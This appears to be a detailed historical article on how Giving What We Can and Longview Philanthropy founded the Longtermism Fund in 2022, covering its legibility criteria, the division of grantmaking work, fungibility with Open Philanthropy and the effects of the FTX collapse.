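# The Founding of the Longtermism Fund by Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy in 2022

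## Giving to longtermist causes before August 2022

The Longtermism Fund was a pooled charitable fund for work on risks that could cut short humanity's future, such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy opened it to the public in August 2022. Giving What We Can encourages people to give away part of their income, and Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good.

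Longtermism is the view that people today should treat making the far future go better as one of their main moral priorities. The usual argument is that, if humanity survives, far more people may live in the centuries ahead than are alive today. If their lives count as much as anyone's, even a small change in the odds that they will exist matters a great deal. Longtermists therefore pay attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

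A donor can care about these risks without accepting longtermism. In a comment on a 2023 announcement by EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds, a manager of one fund said they thought relatively few of its grants depended on longtermism as a philosophical position. The manager added that many probably made sense only to someone who saw a real chance of large-scale disaster from AI or biology within 20 to 100 years.

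### The two founders in mid-2022

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Its co-founder, the philosopher William MacAskill, published *What We Owe The Future*, a book on longtermism, in the month the fund opened, according to the organisation's *August Newsletter 2022* (2022). Giving What We Can's *Our strategy and plans* lists the number of pledges, the share of people keeping them and the amount donated among the outcomes staff planned to track. Many people associated the organisation with global health. It had been officially neutral between causes since 2015, but it made little effort to show this on its website until 2020.

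In 2016 Giving What We Can merged its operations with those of its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then moved the charities on its own giving trust to the Centre's new donation platform, EA Funds. Starting in late 2021, EA Funds narrowed its work to grantmaking and Giving What We Can took over the platform, soft-launching a rebranded version in April 2022 and announcing the change on 23 May (Giving What We Can, 2022).

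Staff gave practical reasons for the move. Giving What We Can's site drew almost ten times as many visitors as the EA Funds site and was already its largest source of new donors. Many users of the old platform had also been surprised by some of the grants their money funded. The new portal would therefore put more weight on legible options, where donors without specialist knowledge can easily follow the case for a grant, in every cause area.

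Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It advised major donors, briefing them on particular risks and recommending grants. *Longview Philanthropy*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three focus areas as of July 2022: reducing existential risk, researching which global problems deserve priority, and reforming institutions to take better account of the long term.

Longview was also hiring grantmakers. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (Kit, 2022) described a programme that had started in December 2021 and could initially grant up to $10 million. Its only commitment so far was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy organisation. Carl Robichaud, the programme's co-lead, was working on contract and would join Longview full-time in September 2022. Longview was recruiting a second co-lead and another grantmaker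 for other existential risks.

People outside effective altruism had noticed Longview's entry into nuclear security funding. The MacArthur Foundation, long a major nuclear funder, was leaving the field, and Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated the resulting gap at around $5 million a year, even after counting new entrants "like Longview". Longview had a fair amount of standing in nuclear security for a young organisation, but its capacity to judge AI or biosecurity grants was less visible from the outside.

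### From a donation to a grant

Donors to a pooled fund give money, usually through a website, without choosing which charities receive it. The platform combines their donations. Appointed grantmakers then find candidates, either by inviting applications or by searching for themselves, investigate them, and decide which to fund and how much to give each. The total depends on how much donors have given. Giving What We Can said in its report on the Longtermism Fund's first round that donations received to date had determined the size of the grants. The fund then pays the recipients and publishes its reasons. Donors who dislike the reasons can stop giving, but they have little other control.

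Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the older longtermist fund run by EA Funds, applied in open rounds. Adam Gleave, one of its managers, explained in December 2020 that the managers scored each proposal from −5 to +5, with zero meaning no impact and 2.5 the threshold for funding. The managers' average score determined whether a proposal was funded, so one or two enthusiastic managers could secure a grant as long as no other manager strongly opposed it. Recipients had to report on how they had spent the money.

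This arrangement let small donors fund people they could not easily have paid themselves. Gleave pointed out that an individual could not make a tax-efficient gift directly to another individual, such as a researcher between jobs, but a fund inside a charity often could. He conceded that donors who knew more than the managers about a particular project might do better giving on their own.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund offered small donors

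The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which EA Funds has since closed, was the obvious choice in mid-2022 for anyone who wanted to give to longtermist work without picking recipients. It was the most popular longtermist option among Giving What We Can's members, according to *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022). The fund aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks (risks of severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover), especially those from AI and pandemics, and to promote longtermist ideas.

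Its managers chose to make small grants because they saw a comparative advantage in funding researchers and small projects, which individual donors struggled to fund and where large foundations were less active (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reported 27 grants totaling $1,650,795, an average of about $61,000. The managers had spent $1.4 million in all of 2020 and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021.

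Established organisations were a poor fit for this way of working. In the Long-Term Future Fund's "Ask Us Anything" thread in December 2020, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's volunteer managers, said the managers lacked the capacity to keep checking whether a growing organisation deserved $500,000 or $1 million a year. Three grants of $500,000 would also have used up almost the whole budget. He preferred to act more like a venture investor, backing projects early and leaving others to take over once the projects were established. Gleave described the approach as "hits-based", meaning that the managers accepted that many projects would fail for the sake of the few that might succeed spectacularly.

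Newcomers had little to go on when judging grants like these. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund (2021) described a grant for a year of independent research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. The recipient had recently finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing. The case for him rested partly on his posts on a specialist forum and his collaboration with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher on the fund's team who did not vote on the grant. The grant may have been excellent, but a reader would have to know the research area, and probably some of the people in it, to judge.

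Gleave thought the fund's biggest problem had historically been unclear messaging, especially to new donors. In a survey, many donors had been disappointed to find no grants on climate change, and others were surprised at how many grants went to AI. The managers rewrote the fund's page to make its focus clearer. They also received about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little, though Gleave warned that the people who wrote in might not represent donors as a whole.

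### The idea of a second, more mainstream fund

The proposal for a separate fund came up in the same "Ask Us Anything" thread, which ran from 4 to 7 December 2020. Someone asked about the LTFF's plans for the next three to ten years. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, replied that giving to the LTFF required a lot of trust, because many of its grants were speculative and hard for outsiders to understand. He saw significant demand for an option that required less trust, and suggested a second, more "mainstream" fund that might support most of the established longtermist institutes.

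Vollmer acknowledged that the second fund's money would be highly fungible with that of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area. If small donors gave more to an institute, Open Philanthropy might give it less and spend the difference elsewhere. He still thought the fund would be a better introduction to longtermism for interested donors.

One participant was uncomfortable recommending EA Funds to friends who broadly shared the movement's ideas but didn't belong to it, because some of the grants looked strange to anyone moderately sceptical. This concern came partly from the April 2019 grants, and the participant felt it less strongly about more recent ones. The participant wanted a good default to recommend to friends, comparable to the top charities chosen by GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health. The LTFF could then keep making odd and risky grants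 without worrying about its public image.

Another participant thought this should be easy enough to set up. The fund could support organisations, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that had a track record, a theory of change that was simple to explain, or the backing of a respected university. The first participant agreed that somebody could simply list ten organisations and give each a tenth of the money, but worried that inviting the public to donate might be manipulative if every dollar merely replaced one of Open Philanthropy's. The reply was that the fund could say openly that this would happen. Saying so would avoid deceiving donors, but it would leave open how much their money would add.

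Elsewhere in the thread, one LTFF manager argued that a fund whose reasoning outsiders can follow is easier to hold to account and likely to attract more donations. Another believed that pressure to make safer grants had already considerably reduced the fund's expected value. Splitting the fund in two would relieve that pressure, and one reply described such a split as "tentatively on the roadmap". Gleave separately raised the possibility of a fund for more established organisations, though his concern was how much scrutiny large grants need.

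EA Funds never built a "Legible Longtermism Fund". Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, gave the only account of why, in a comment on the Longtermism Fund's launch announcement in August 2022. As he understood it, the EA Funds team had considered the idea with input from LTFF managers and liked it, but lacked the capacity. His account is second-hand, but it fits what Vollmer wrote in 2020, that grantmaking capacity was the main constraint on EA Funds. Caleb, of EA Funds, commented on the same announcement that he had been involved in some of the strategic decisions behind the new fund.

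By the spring of 2022, the organisation that had wanted a legible fund no longer ran the donation platform. Giving What We Can now ran it and was looking for legible options to offer there, but it still needed somebody to choose the grants.

### Who paid for longtermist work in 2022

Small donors supplied a minor part of the money. In early 2022, *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* used "napkin math" to estimate that 60% of effective altruism funding across all causes came from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and another 20% came through GiveWell.

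The FTX Future Fund, a second large longtermist funder, was backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched publicly in late February 2022 and lasted until the exchange collapsed that November. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months, more than ninety times what the LTFF had spent in all of 2020. Forty-one awards of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million of the Future Fund's total.

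The Future Fund also made small grants. It gave more than a hundred people, called regrantors, their own budgets to recommend grants from. Over thirty of its awards helped individuals train or change careers, some of them in AI safety, and were close to the LTFF's speciality. The Future Fund received over 1,700 applications through an open call and funded 69 of them, about 4%.

The two big funders are harder to compare than their totals suggest. In a discussion of *Historical EA funding data*, a tally of public grant records from 2022, one commenter counted $97 million in longtermist grants from FTX so far that year and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The FTX figure is plausible. Fortune (2022) reported total awards of $160 million by 1 September, and Sempere (2022) guessed that 50% to 80% of the grants were longtermist, which would be $80 million to $128 million. The Open Philanthropy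 figure is probably too low, because Open Philanthropy often published grants months after making them.

The same commenter also mistakenly concluded that FTX had given ten times as much to AI work. Open Philanthropy's downloadable data showed only one label per grant, and listed one AI grant of more than $13 million under "longtermism" instead. The tally also left out Longview's grants, because Longview had not published the data.

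According to the EA Forum entry, Longview had received $15 million from the Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. The $15 million was for Longview to regrant independently on nuclear weapons policy, global priorities research and other longtermist issues. It made up roughly a fifth of what the Future Fund's staff had awarded outside the regranting programme and the open call. The $500,000, which Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* dates to April 2022, supported Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking over two years.

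The LTFF was in a similar position. EA Funds acknowledged in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had been paying a substantial share of the LTFF's budget, and the LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, had worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021. In mid-2022, a small donor would have found it hard to give independently of the big foundations through either organisation's grantmakers.

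## The August 2022 launch and the division of work

Giving What We Can chose Longview as its grantmaker, and the two organisations announced the Longtermism Fund on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 August 2022. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can wrote the post with Simran Dhaliwal and Kit Harris of Longview. They presented the fund as a companion to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for donors who prefer to support larger organisations whose work takes less background knowledge to understand.

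### What the fund would support

Townsend and colleagues defined the fund's scope broadly. It would support work that reduces existential and catastrophic risks, such as those from pandemics, nuclear war and misaligned AI, and work that promotes, improves and implements key longtermist ideas.

Within that scope, the fund would focus on organisations that met at least one of two criteria. The first was a compelling and transparent case for cost-effectiveness that most donors interested in longtermism would understand. The second was that the organisation stood to benefit from having many donors instead of one big one. The post's example was an organisation that promotes longtermist ideas to the public, which might be more effective if many people funded it.

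The two criteria were joined by "and/or", so an organisation with a hard-to-follow case could in principle qualify by needing broad support. Townsend seems to have had something stricter in mind, because he wrote of the fund's "requirement for legibility" when he answered a question under the post the next day. The test was still fairly lenient, since it concerned donors already interested in longtermism, and Longview did not have to find grants that would persuade someone who doubted the whole idea.

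The post named four organisations that the fund would probably have supported if it had been paying out money that day:

- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security works on preventing and responding to public health crises, including pandemics. A participant in the 2020 discussion of a more mainstream fund had suggested the same organisation.
- The Council on Strategic Risks looks for the nuclear weapons and policies most likely to lead to escalation, such as nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and works with decision-makers to address them. Longview had already committed money to it.
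- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) does research meant to shift AI development towards provably safe systems and away from ones that people could lose control over.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does policy research on how to manage the arrival of advanced AI.

None of the four existed mainly to spread longtermist ideas, although spreading them was half of the fund's stated scope and the only example given of work that might need many donors. From the start, the fund looked more focused on reducing risks than on promoting longtermism.

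### A call to action for readers of a book

William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* came out in the United States on 16 August, five days after the announcement, and in Britain on 1 September. Townsend and colleagues timed the launch with the book in mind. They expected the book, along with popular creators who were taking up the same ideas, to help make longtermism significantly more mainstream, and they asked what the "call to action" would be. They thought many people could contribute most through their careers, but that for many others, perhaps most, donating was the most straightforward way to help.

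The post also expressed the hope that giving would change how donors thought. They might be more likely to consider future generations when they voted, chose a career or talked with friends. The post offered no evidence for this effect, which would be hard to measure.

As part of a large publicity campaign, MacAskill had given interviews to *TIME*, *The Guardian* and the podcasts of Tim Ferriss and Ezra Klein, among others, by 26 August, when Giving What We Can sent out its monthly newsletter. The newsletter announced the book and "our new Longtermism Fund" together. It described the fund as directing money to highly effective organisations that work to safeguard humanity's long-term future, generally by reducing global catastrophic and existential risks. It then added that the fund "also supports" work on longtermist ideas. The newsletter left out the two selection criteria, so readers had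 to click through to learn how the fund differed from the LTFF.

All proceeds from MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* go to the Longtermism Fund, according to the book's website, which describes the fund in almost the same words as the newsletter. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) gives some idea of the sums. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of both founders, earned £119,614 in royalties on the book that year, and Effective Ventures (2024) reported another £47,221 for the year after.

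Neither set of accounts shows which of the charity's funds received this money, so the figures are consistent with the website's statement but cannot confirm it. Royalties from *The Precipice*, an earlier book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, had their own fund.

The founders hoped individual donors would provide much more money than royalties. They noted that GiveWell was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year and more than a hundred thousand individuals had contributed. In the best case, they wrote, the Longtermism Fund could grow similarly and become a significant part of longtermist funding.

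GiveWell had raised a record $595 million in 2021, according to Giving What We Can. That was more than 400 times what the LTFF had spent in 2020. Townsend and colleagues set no target or date, so the comparison is best read as a statement of ambition. It helps explain why they cared so much about legibility, since a fund is unlikely to attract a hundred thousand donors if only specialists can understand its grants.

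### Who started the fund and who chose the grants

Giving What We Can started the fund and then asked Longview to manage the grantmaking. It chose Longview for its reputation among organisations that promote effective giving and because Longview agreed with its goals for the fund. The clearest account of this is in Townsend (2023), *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, which uses the name the fund took that November.

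Giving What We Can also hosted the fund on its donation platform and handled communications. Its staff wrote the launch copy, even though two of the three people named on the Forum post worked for Longview. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the December report on the first grants, confirmed that Longview was responsible for research and grantmaking. Giving What We Can's staff wrote the grant reports with Longview's help, so donors mostly read descriptions of the grants written by the organisation that had not chosen them.

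Longview's staff already spent thousands of hours a year investigating grants for wealthy donors, and they selected those that fitted the fund's scope instead of setting up a separate research operation. They would often choose organisations they knew well, for example because Longview had provided early funding or helped to found them. Giving What We Can explained on the fund's page that in other cases they would rely on their own judgement of another funder's evaluation. The size of each grant would depend partly on how much the recipient needed.

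This division of work made the new fund cheap to run. Nobody had to hire grantmakers before knowing whether donors would contribute, and small donors benefited from research that much richer people were already using. The fund would therefore mostly support organisations that Longview might have recommended to other donors anyway.

The fund's page listed several managers, but Townsend said in the comments on the announcement that everyone at Longview would play a role. For subjects outside the managers' focus areas, such as AI and biosecurity, he expected experts to inform the grants heavily, including people at Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Giving What We Can had also asked Open Philanthropy staff about the plan before the launch and received positive feedback. Small donors to the fund were therefore relying partly on the judgement of the two largest longtermist funders, especially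 on AI.

Longview has since described the partnership a little differently, stating on its website that it partnered with Giving What We Can to create the fund and recommended the grants "with input from" Giving What We Can's research team. The accounts from 2022 and 2023 mention no regular role for those researchers in choosing grants. In August 2022 Townsend, one of the researchers, called Longview "primarily responsible" for grantmaking, which allows for some advice from the researchers but suggests they had no formal role.

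Townsend's 2023 evaluation also suggests that his team did not help choose the grants. He wrote that the team had limited expertise in grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. It had to ask Longview for private documents to find out why the fund had made particular grants, and for several of them it saw only what Longview had told donors. If the team had helped choose the grants, it would presumably have known more. Longview may have been referring to occasional comments or to a later period, but nothing on record from the fund's first year is substantial enough to be called "input".

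The two organisations also differ over who deserves credit for the idea. Longview's wording suggests that they created the fund jointly, while Giving What We Can says on the fund's page only that it was "involved in" the creation. In the 2023 evaluation, Townsend wrote that Giving What We Can had "pushed for" the fund's creation. His account is probably the better guide, because he was disclosing a conflict of interest and had good reason to be exact about what his employer had done.

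### Who held the money

In August 2022 neither founder was a separate legal entity. Both were projects of Effective Ventures, the shared name of two legally separate charities, one British and one American, that provide projects with sponsorship and operational support, according to Effective Ventures' *EV's Structure and Charitable Status*. Giving What We Can had been part of Effective Ventures for years. Longview joined in January 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022). Anyone who donated to the Longtermism Fund through Giving What We Can's platform was legally giving to Effective Ventures.

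The names were confusing at the time. On 17 August 2022, six days after the fund opened, the British charity changed its name from the Centre for Effective Altruism to Effective Ventures Foundation. The Centre for Effective Altruism continued as one of several projects inside the renamed charity, and the American charity was still using the old name. Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022), published on 15 September, warned donors that they might see the new name when they gave.

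In its British accounts, Effective Ventures put money given through the platform into a restricted fund called "GWWC Grantmaking". It could spend this money only under the conditions donors had set, and not on general costs. The accounts do not list the Longtermism Fund separately. They show that GWWC Grantmaking received about £2.9 million in the year to June 2023 and paid no grants, although the Longtermism Fund was due to pay its first grants in January 2023. Some of the Longtermism Fund's money was therefore probably recorded under another heading or held by the American charity.

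The trustees of Effective Ventures had final legal responsibility but left day-to-day operations to the chief executive and the director of each project. The trustees of the British charity included MacAskill and Claire Zabel, a programme director at Open Philanthropy, the charity's largest funder. Another trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, which ran the Future Fund. Effective Ventures therefore included the book's author, the fund named on the book's website, and people from both of the big longtermist funders.

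GovAI, one of the four likely grantees, was also part of Effective Ventures, which it had joined in late 2021 after leaving the University of Oxford. By the end of June 2022, GovAI had spent about £0.7 million and still held £4.9 million, according to Effective Ventures. A grant from the Longtermism Fund to GovAI would have passed between two projects within Effective Ventures. When GovAI later returned £166,235 left over from an LTFF grant, Effective Ventures recorded the payment as a transfer between its own funds.

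Such a grant could have been sensible, and Effective Ventures housed so many of the movement's organisations that overlaps were hard to avoid. But donors could not have learned from the announcement that the two organisations shared a parent. Townsend listed this as a conflict of interest in 2023, when Giving What We Can was evaluating Longview. Longview left Effective Ventures on 1 February 2024, and Giving What We Can completed its departure on 31 August that year.

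### What the founders promised donors

Townsend and colleagues said the fund would make grants about once a quarter. They also promised to put more emphasis than the LTFF did on explaining the reasoning behind each grant, in terms that people with different levels of background knowledge could understand.

The reporting schedule was less clear. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who often wrote about effective altruism's funders, asked in the comments whether the fund would publish write-ups like those of EA Funds. Townsend replied on 13 August that it would release payout reports "each quarter when we disburse funds (likely bi-annually)". Taken literally, this gives two conflicting schedules, quarterly and twice a year. Staff had not settled on a format in August, but they meant to explain every grant. By December, Giving What We Can was planning a report about every six months.

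Organisations could not apply for money at first. Townsend confirmed this in reply to a commenter and said the founders planned to review the policy within the first year. The fund had no open rounds like the LTFF's, so an organisation that wanted support had to come to Longview's attention through its staff, its advisers or another funder.

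## The case for the fund and the objections to it

Townsend and colleagues gave donors three reasons to contribute: they could help reduce the chance of a catastrophe, expert grantmakers would choose where the money went, and giving through a fund was more efficient than giving alone. The founders also raised the most serious objection, that large funders might respond by giving less. Nuño Sempere raised two more objections, about legibility and expertise, in the comments on launch day.

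### Three reasons to give

The case for giving to reduce catastrophic risk rests on the number of lives at stake. Townsend (2022) made this case in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*, six months before the launch. He started from the estimate that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, and argued that longtermists should expect to do at least as well. As an illustration, he supposed that $5 billion would reduce existential risk by 0.01% and that 100 trillion future lives were at stake. The money would then save an expected 10 billion lives, at 50 cents each.

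Almost all of that result comes from counting people who do not exist yet. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today counted, and the risk were extinction, the same $5 billion would save an expected 800,000 lives at $6,250 each, slightly more than the global health figure. Townsend based the $5 billion on the gut feelings of a handful of people and warned readers to take it very lightly. The argument also applies equally to the LTFF, so it is a reason to give to the cause but not to this fund in particular.

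The argument from expertise is more practical. Someone with $500 to give cannot reasonably spend weeks investigating a biosecurity institute, but Longview's staff could, and they were already doing such work for wealthy clients. On the page for its *Transformative AI Fund*, which EA Funds launched in August 2026, Giving What We Can still describes pooled funds with specialised grantmakers as generally the best way for donors to support work on global catastrophic risks.

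Pooling their money also helps donors avoid overfunding some organizations and neglecting others. Suppose a thousand people hear that a laboratory needs $50,000 and each send it $100. The laboratory ends up with twice what it asked for, and a less well-known one gets nothing. A fund's grantmakers can ask both laboratories how much they could use and divide the money accordingly. This keeps small donors from duplicating each other's gifts, but the fund may still duplicate grants from a large foundation that is considering the same laboratories.

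### A worked example of fungibility

By 2022, many donors wondered whether their money still mattered. In *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, Benjamin Todd estimated that about $50 billion had been committed to effective altruism. He had seen several people say they were unsure their donations would do any good, because large donors were taking all the opportunities. Todd disagreed, and Townsend built on his argument.

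To illustrate the worry, suppose a charity needs $1,000,000 for the coming year and a large funder is willing to cover all of it. The Longtermism Fund then gives the charity $70,000. The large funder notices and gives only $930,000.

| Invented case | Large funder gives | Fund gives | Charity receives | Money freed for the large funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large funder covers everything; no gift from the fund | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | – |
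| Large funder covers everything; the fund gives | $930,000 | $70,000 | $1,000,000 | $70,000 |
| Large funder covers only half; no gift from the fund | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | – |
| Large funder covers only half; the fund gives | $500,000 | $70,000 | $570,000 | $0 |

When the large funder covers everything, the charity has as much money as it would have had without the fund. The large funder still has the $70,000 and will spend it on whatever it supports next. If that next grant does 90% as much good per dollar, the donors achieve 90% of the good they expected, but through a different grant. If the large funder saves the money for ten years, the donors' effect is delayed by ten years.

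If the large funder will pay only half and no other donor would have filled the gap, the charity gets the full benefit of the $70,000.

Large funders have sometimes chosen not to fill a funding gap completely for this reason. In 2014, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* described two donors who are each willing to fill the same gap, but who each do better by keeping quiet and waiting for the other to pay. GiveWell preferred that the two be honest and split the cost. It also arranged for Good Ventures, a large foundation that followed its recommendations, to announce its grants before the end-of-year giving season, so that the foundation could not adjust them to what individuals gave.

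For its 2015 recommendations, GiveWell used splitting, in which a funder pays only its "fair share" of a funding gap. In notes of a 2016 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Professor S. Nageeb Ali said he had not come across the strategy before but thought it defensible.

Splitting works less well over several years because an unfilled gap can carry over, as *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out. In the invented example, the charity starts the second year $430,000 short instead of $500,000. If the large funder again pays half of the gap, it pays $35,000 less than it would have, so it has in effect recovered half of the original gift.

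Townsend and colleagues expected the Longtermism Fund's situation to be closer to the case where the large funder covers everything. They wrote that major funders would "in many cases" respond to its grants by giving less. Longview's close contact with those funders made this more likely, because a foundation can only adjust to a grant it knows about.

### The founders' five replies

Townsend and colleagues thought it was good to free up other funders' money, because those funders would spend it on similar work. But they warned that donors whose values differed from those of Open Philanthropy, or from those behind Longview's other grantmaking, might not want to give to the fund.

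This candid warning matters more than its place in a list of reassurances suggests, because the fund was for people who wanted to understand what they were paying for. If their $70,000 freed up $70,000 at Open Philanthropy, they might in effect be paying for a grant they could not understand or would not have chosen. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the fund's page under its later name, advises donors to look through Open Philanthropy's grants to see whether they share its values. Many of Longview's recommendations are not public, according to the same page, so donors can make only part of the comparison.

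Donors who do trust Open Philanthropy lose much less. In the February 2022 essay, Townsend discussed the same problem in global health, where Open Philanthropy tried to get equal value from the last dollar it spent on each kind of work. If it succeeded, a displaced dollar would do about as much good elsewhere. Townsend was less sure of this argument than of the rest, and longtermist grants are much harder to compare with one another than grants for malaria nets.

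The founders also expected fungibility to decline as the fund grew. With more money to distribute, it would make sense to spend more time on research, and the fund might find grants that nobody else would have made. They hoped this would happen in the medium or long run, but it depended on donations that had not yet arrived. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, still judged the fund more likely than the LTFF to displace money from other funders.

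Their most convincing reply was about charities that would rather have many donors than one foundation. Townsend had written in February that large donors can displace money but not "the number of individuals supporting an organisation". He gave the example of his own employer, Giving What We Can, which Open Philanthropy had recently funded. The two had agreed to limit how much of Giving What We Can's funding could come from any single donor. Under such a limit, money from other people adds to the total and may allow the large funder to give more. Linch, another commenter on the announcement, found this the most exciting way for the fund to do good. The argument fits the fund's 2024 grants to civil society groups working on European AI rules well, because those groups needed to be independent of any one interest.

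Longview's control over grants weakens the argument that the Longtermism Fund makes charities more independent. A charity supported by the fund receives one payment, in an amount set by Longview. Thousands of people may have contributed, but they cannot each decide to keep supporting the charity if Longview loses interest. How much independence the charity gains depends on whether its critics look at who gave the money or who chose the grant.

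Townsend and colleagues argued that good work was going unfunded, citing the FTX Future Fund, which had accepted only 4% of the applications to its 2022 open call. More money would allow funders to lower their standards a little and support more projects. The general point is sound, but the 4% is poor evidence for it. Beckstead and colleagues had advertised the call widely on Twitter and made applying quick and easy, and they received more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. Their first reviewers thought that only 43% were at all plausible and that 20% deserved fairly close consideration. The Future Fund supported 18% of that stronger group, which left roughly 280 serious proposals without funding.

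Some of those 280 may well have been worth funding, but the Future Fund did not turn them down for lack of money. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said they could in principle spend up to $1 billion if they found enough outstanding opportunities (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund*). It would hardly have lowered its bar because the Longtermism Fund had saved it $70,000. The applicants were also often starting new projects, whereas the Longtermism Fund preferred established organisations and took no applications.

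Finally, the founders made the general case for pooled giving, arguing that funds let individuals get the most from their donations by coordinating through expert grantmakers. This answers the fungibility objection only if the grantmakers use what they know about other funders' plans to look for funding gaps. The founders did not promise that the fund would avoid grants that others would have made.

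Together, the replies support a more modest conclusion than Townsend and colleagues' claim that fungibility did not "significantly undermine" the fund's cost-effectiveness. Their claim was reasonable for donors who were happy to support Open Philanthropy's next grant. Whether it held for other donors depended largely on how often the fund could find charities that needed a broad base of support.

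### What the collapse of FTX changed

The fungibility objection depended on large funders having plenty of money. Townsend had warned in his February essay that they might not always have it. He called FTX "highly uncertain", described it as a huge bet on cryptocurrency, and pointed out that even Open Philanthropy was exposed to the falling price of Facebook's shares. The August announcement omitted this warning and referred to "the large amount of funding currently available".

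Three months later, FTX collapsed. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the Future Fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. William MacAskill, whose book had helped launch the Longtermism Fund, was one of the letter's five signatories.

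Holden Karnofsky (2022) responded the same day in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, writing that Open Philanthropy would have to consider many more requests and fund a smaller share of them. Its own capital had also shrunk over the previous year. It paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much to raise its standard for funding, but continued to honour existing ones.

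The pause had ended by January 2023. Holden Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months and checked them against the new standard. About 40% of the money would clearly have qualified, and another 30% would have under some conditions. Karnofsky's best single guess for the share that would have qualified was 55%. He did not think the remaining grants had been bad, but many more good projects had no other funder. He expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise.

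Karnofsky's ranking is much better evidence of unmet need than the 4% acceptance rate, because it concerned grants that experienced staff had already approved and would now turn down. It also strengthened the case for the Longtermism Fund, because money freed at Open Philanthropy would now go to work that met a higher standard, and because some charities that could once have counted on a large funder for their whole budget might now get only part of it, making the fund's $70,000 more likely to be extra money. The Future Fund's broken commitments also showed charities the danger of relying on one rich donor.

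The collapse also made the founders' warning about values more important. With the Future Fund gone, Open Philanthropy accounted for an even larger share of the remaining funding, so a donor who disagreed with its priorities had more reason to hesitate.

### Whether the best grants are easy to explain

Sempere thought the fund's preference for legible work might help longtermism grow, but with the drawback of "screening-off some opportunities". He asked whether the founders expected the best grants to meet their standard of legibility, and whether people at the LTFF or Open Philanthropy agreed. His intuition was that the best grants might not meet it.

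Linch replied that the drawback was smaller than it looked. Skilled grantmakers should be able to recognise a great grant that would be hard to explain, and they could pass it on to another funder. Sempere called this a good point. Longview was well placed to do this because it also advised wealthy donors who did not need a public explanation. But the arrangement would work only for projects that Longview came across.

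Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, who disclosed that he had been involved in some of the planning, was glad to have an option "less weird than LTFF". He thought that excellent but illegible projects already had good sources of money in the LTFF and the FTX regranting programme, though he admitted that he was probably biased. He may well have been right in August 2022, but by mid-November the regranting programme was gone, leaving many of its former applicants with one fewer source of funding. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* describes the LTFF as the most obvious and sometimes the only place that people doing technical AI safety research applied to.

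Townsend conceded more than either of them. He wrote that he might share Sempere's intuition that some of the LTFF's smaller grants could be more cost-effective than a typical Longtermism Fund grant, although this was hard to judge before the new fund had made any. He still saw advantages in legibility. He thought some organisations would prefer money from a fund with many donors and public reasoning, and Parikh and a reviewer at Open Philanthropy agreed. Townsend had also checked the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and thought a significant amount of their longtermist grantmaking was legible enough for the new fund. He concluded that there would be plenty of good grants to support even if the very best ones were obscure.

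Townsend withdrew the concession in November 2023, explaining in a footnote to his evaluation that he had formed his earlier view with a much shallower understanding of both funds. The evaluation found no clear reason to prefer an extra dollar in one fund over the other, and he still described legibility as a constraint that could reduce cost-effectiveness. He advised donors who expected the best opportunities to be illegible that the Longtermism Fund was not an ideal fit for them.

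Townsend had learned a good deal about how the two funds made decisions, but he could not compare the results of their grants, so his change of mind does not settle Sempere's question. A donor could reasonably accept that the fund's rule excluded some excellent projects and still give to the fund, as long as someone else was willing to pay for those projects.

### Expertise in AI and biosecurity

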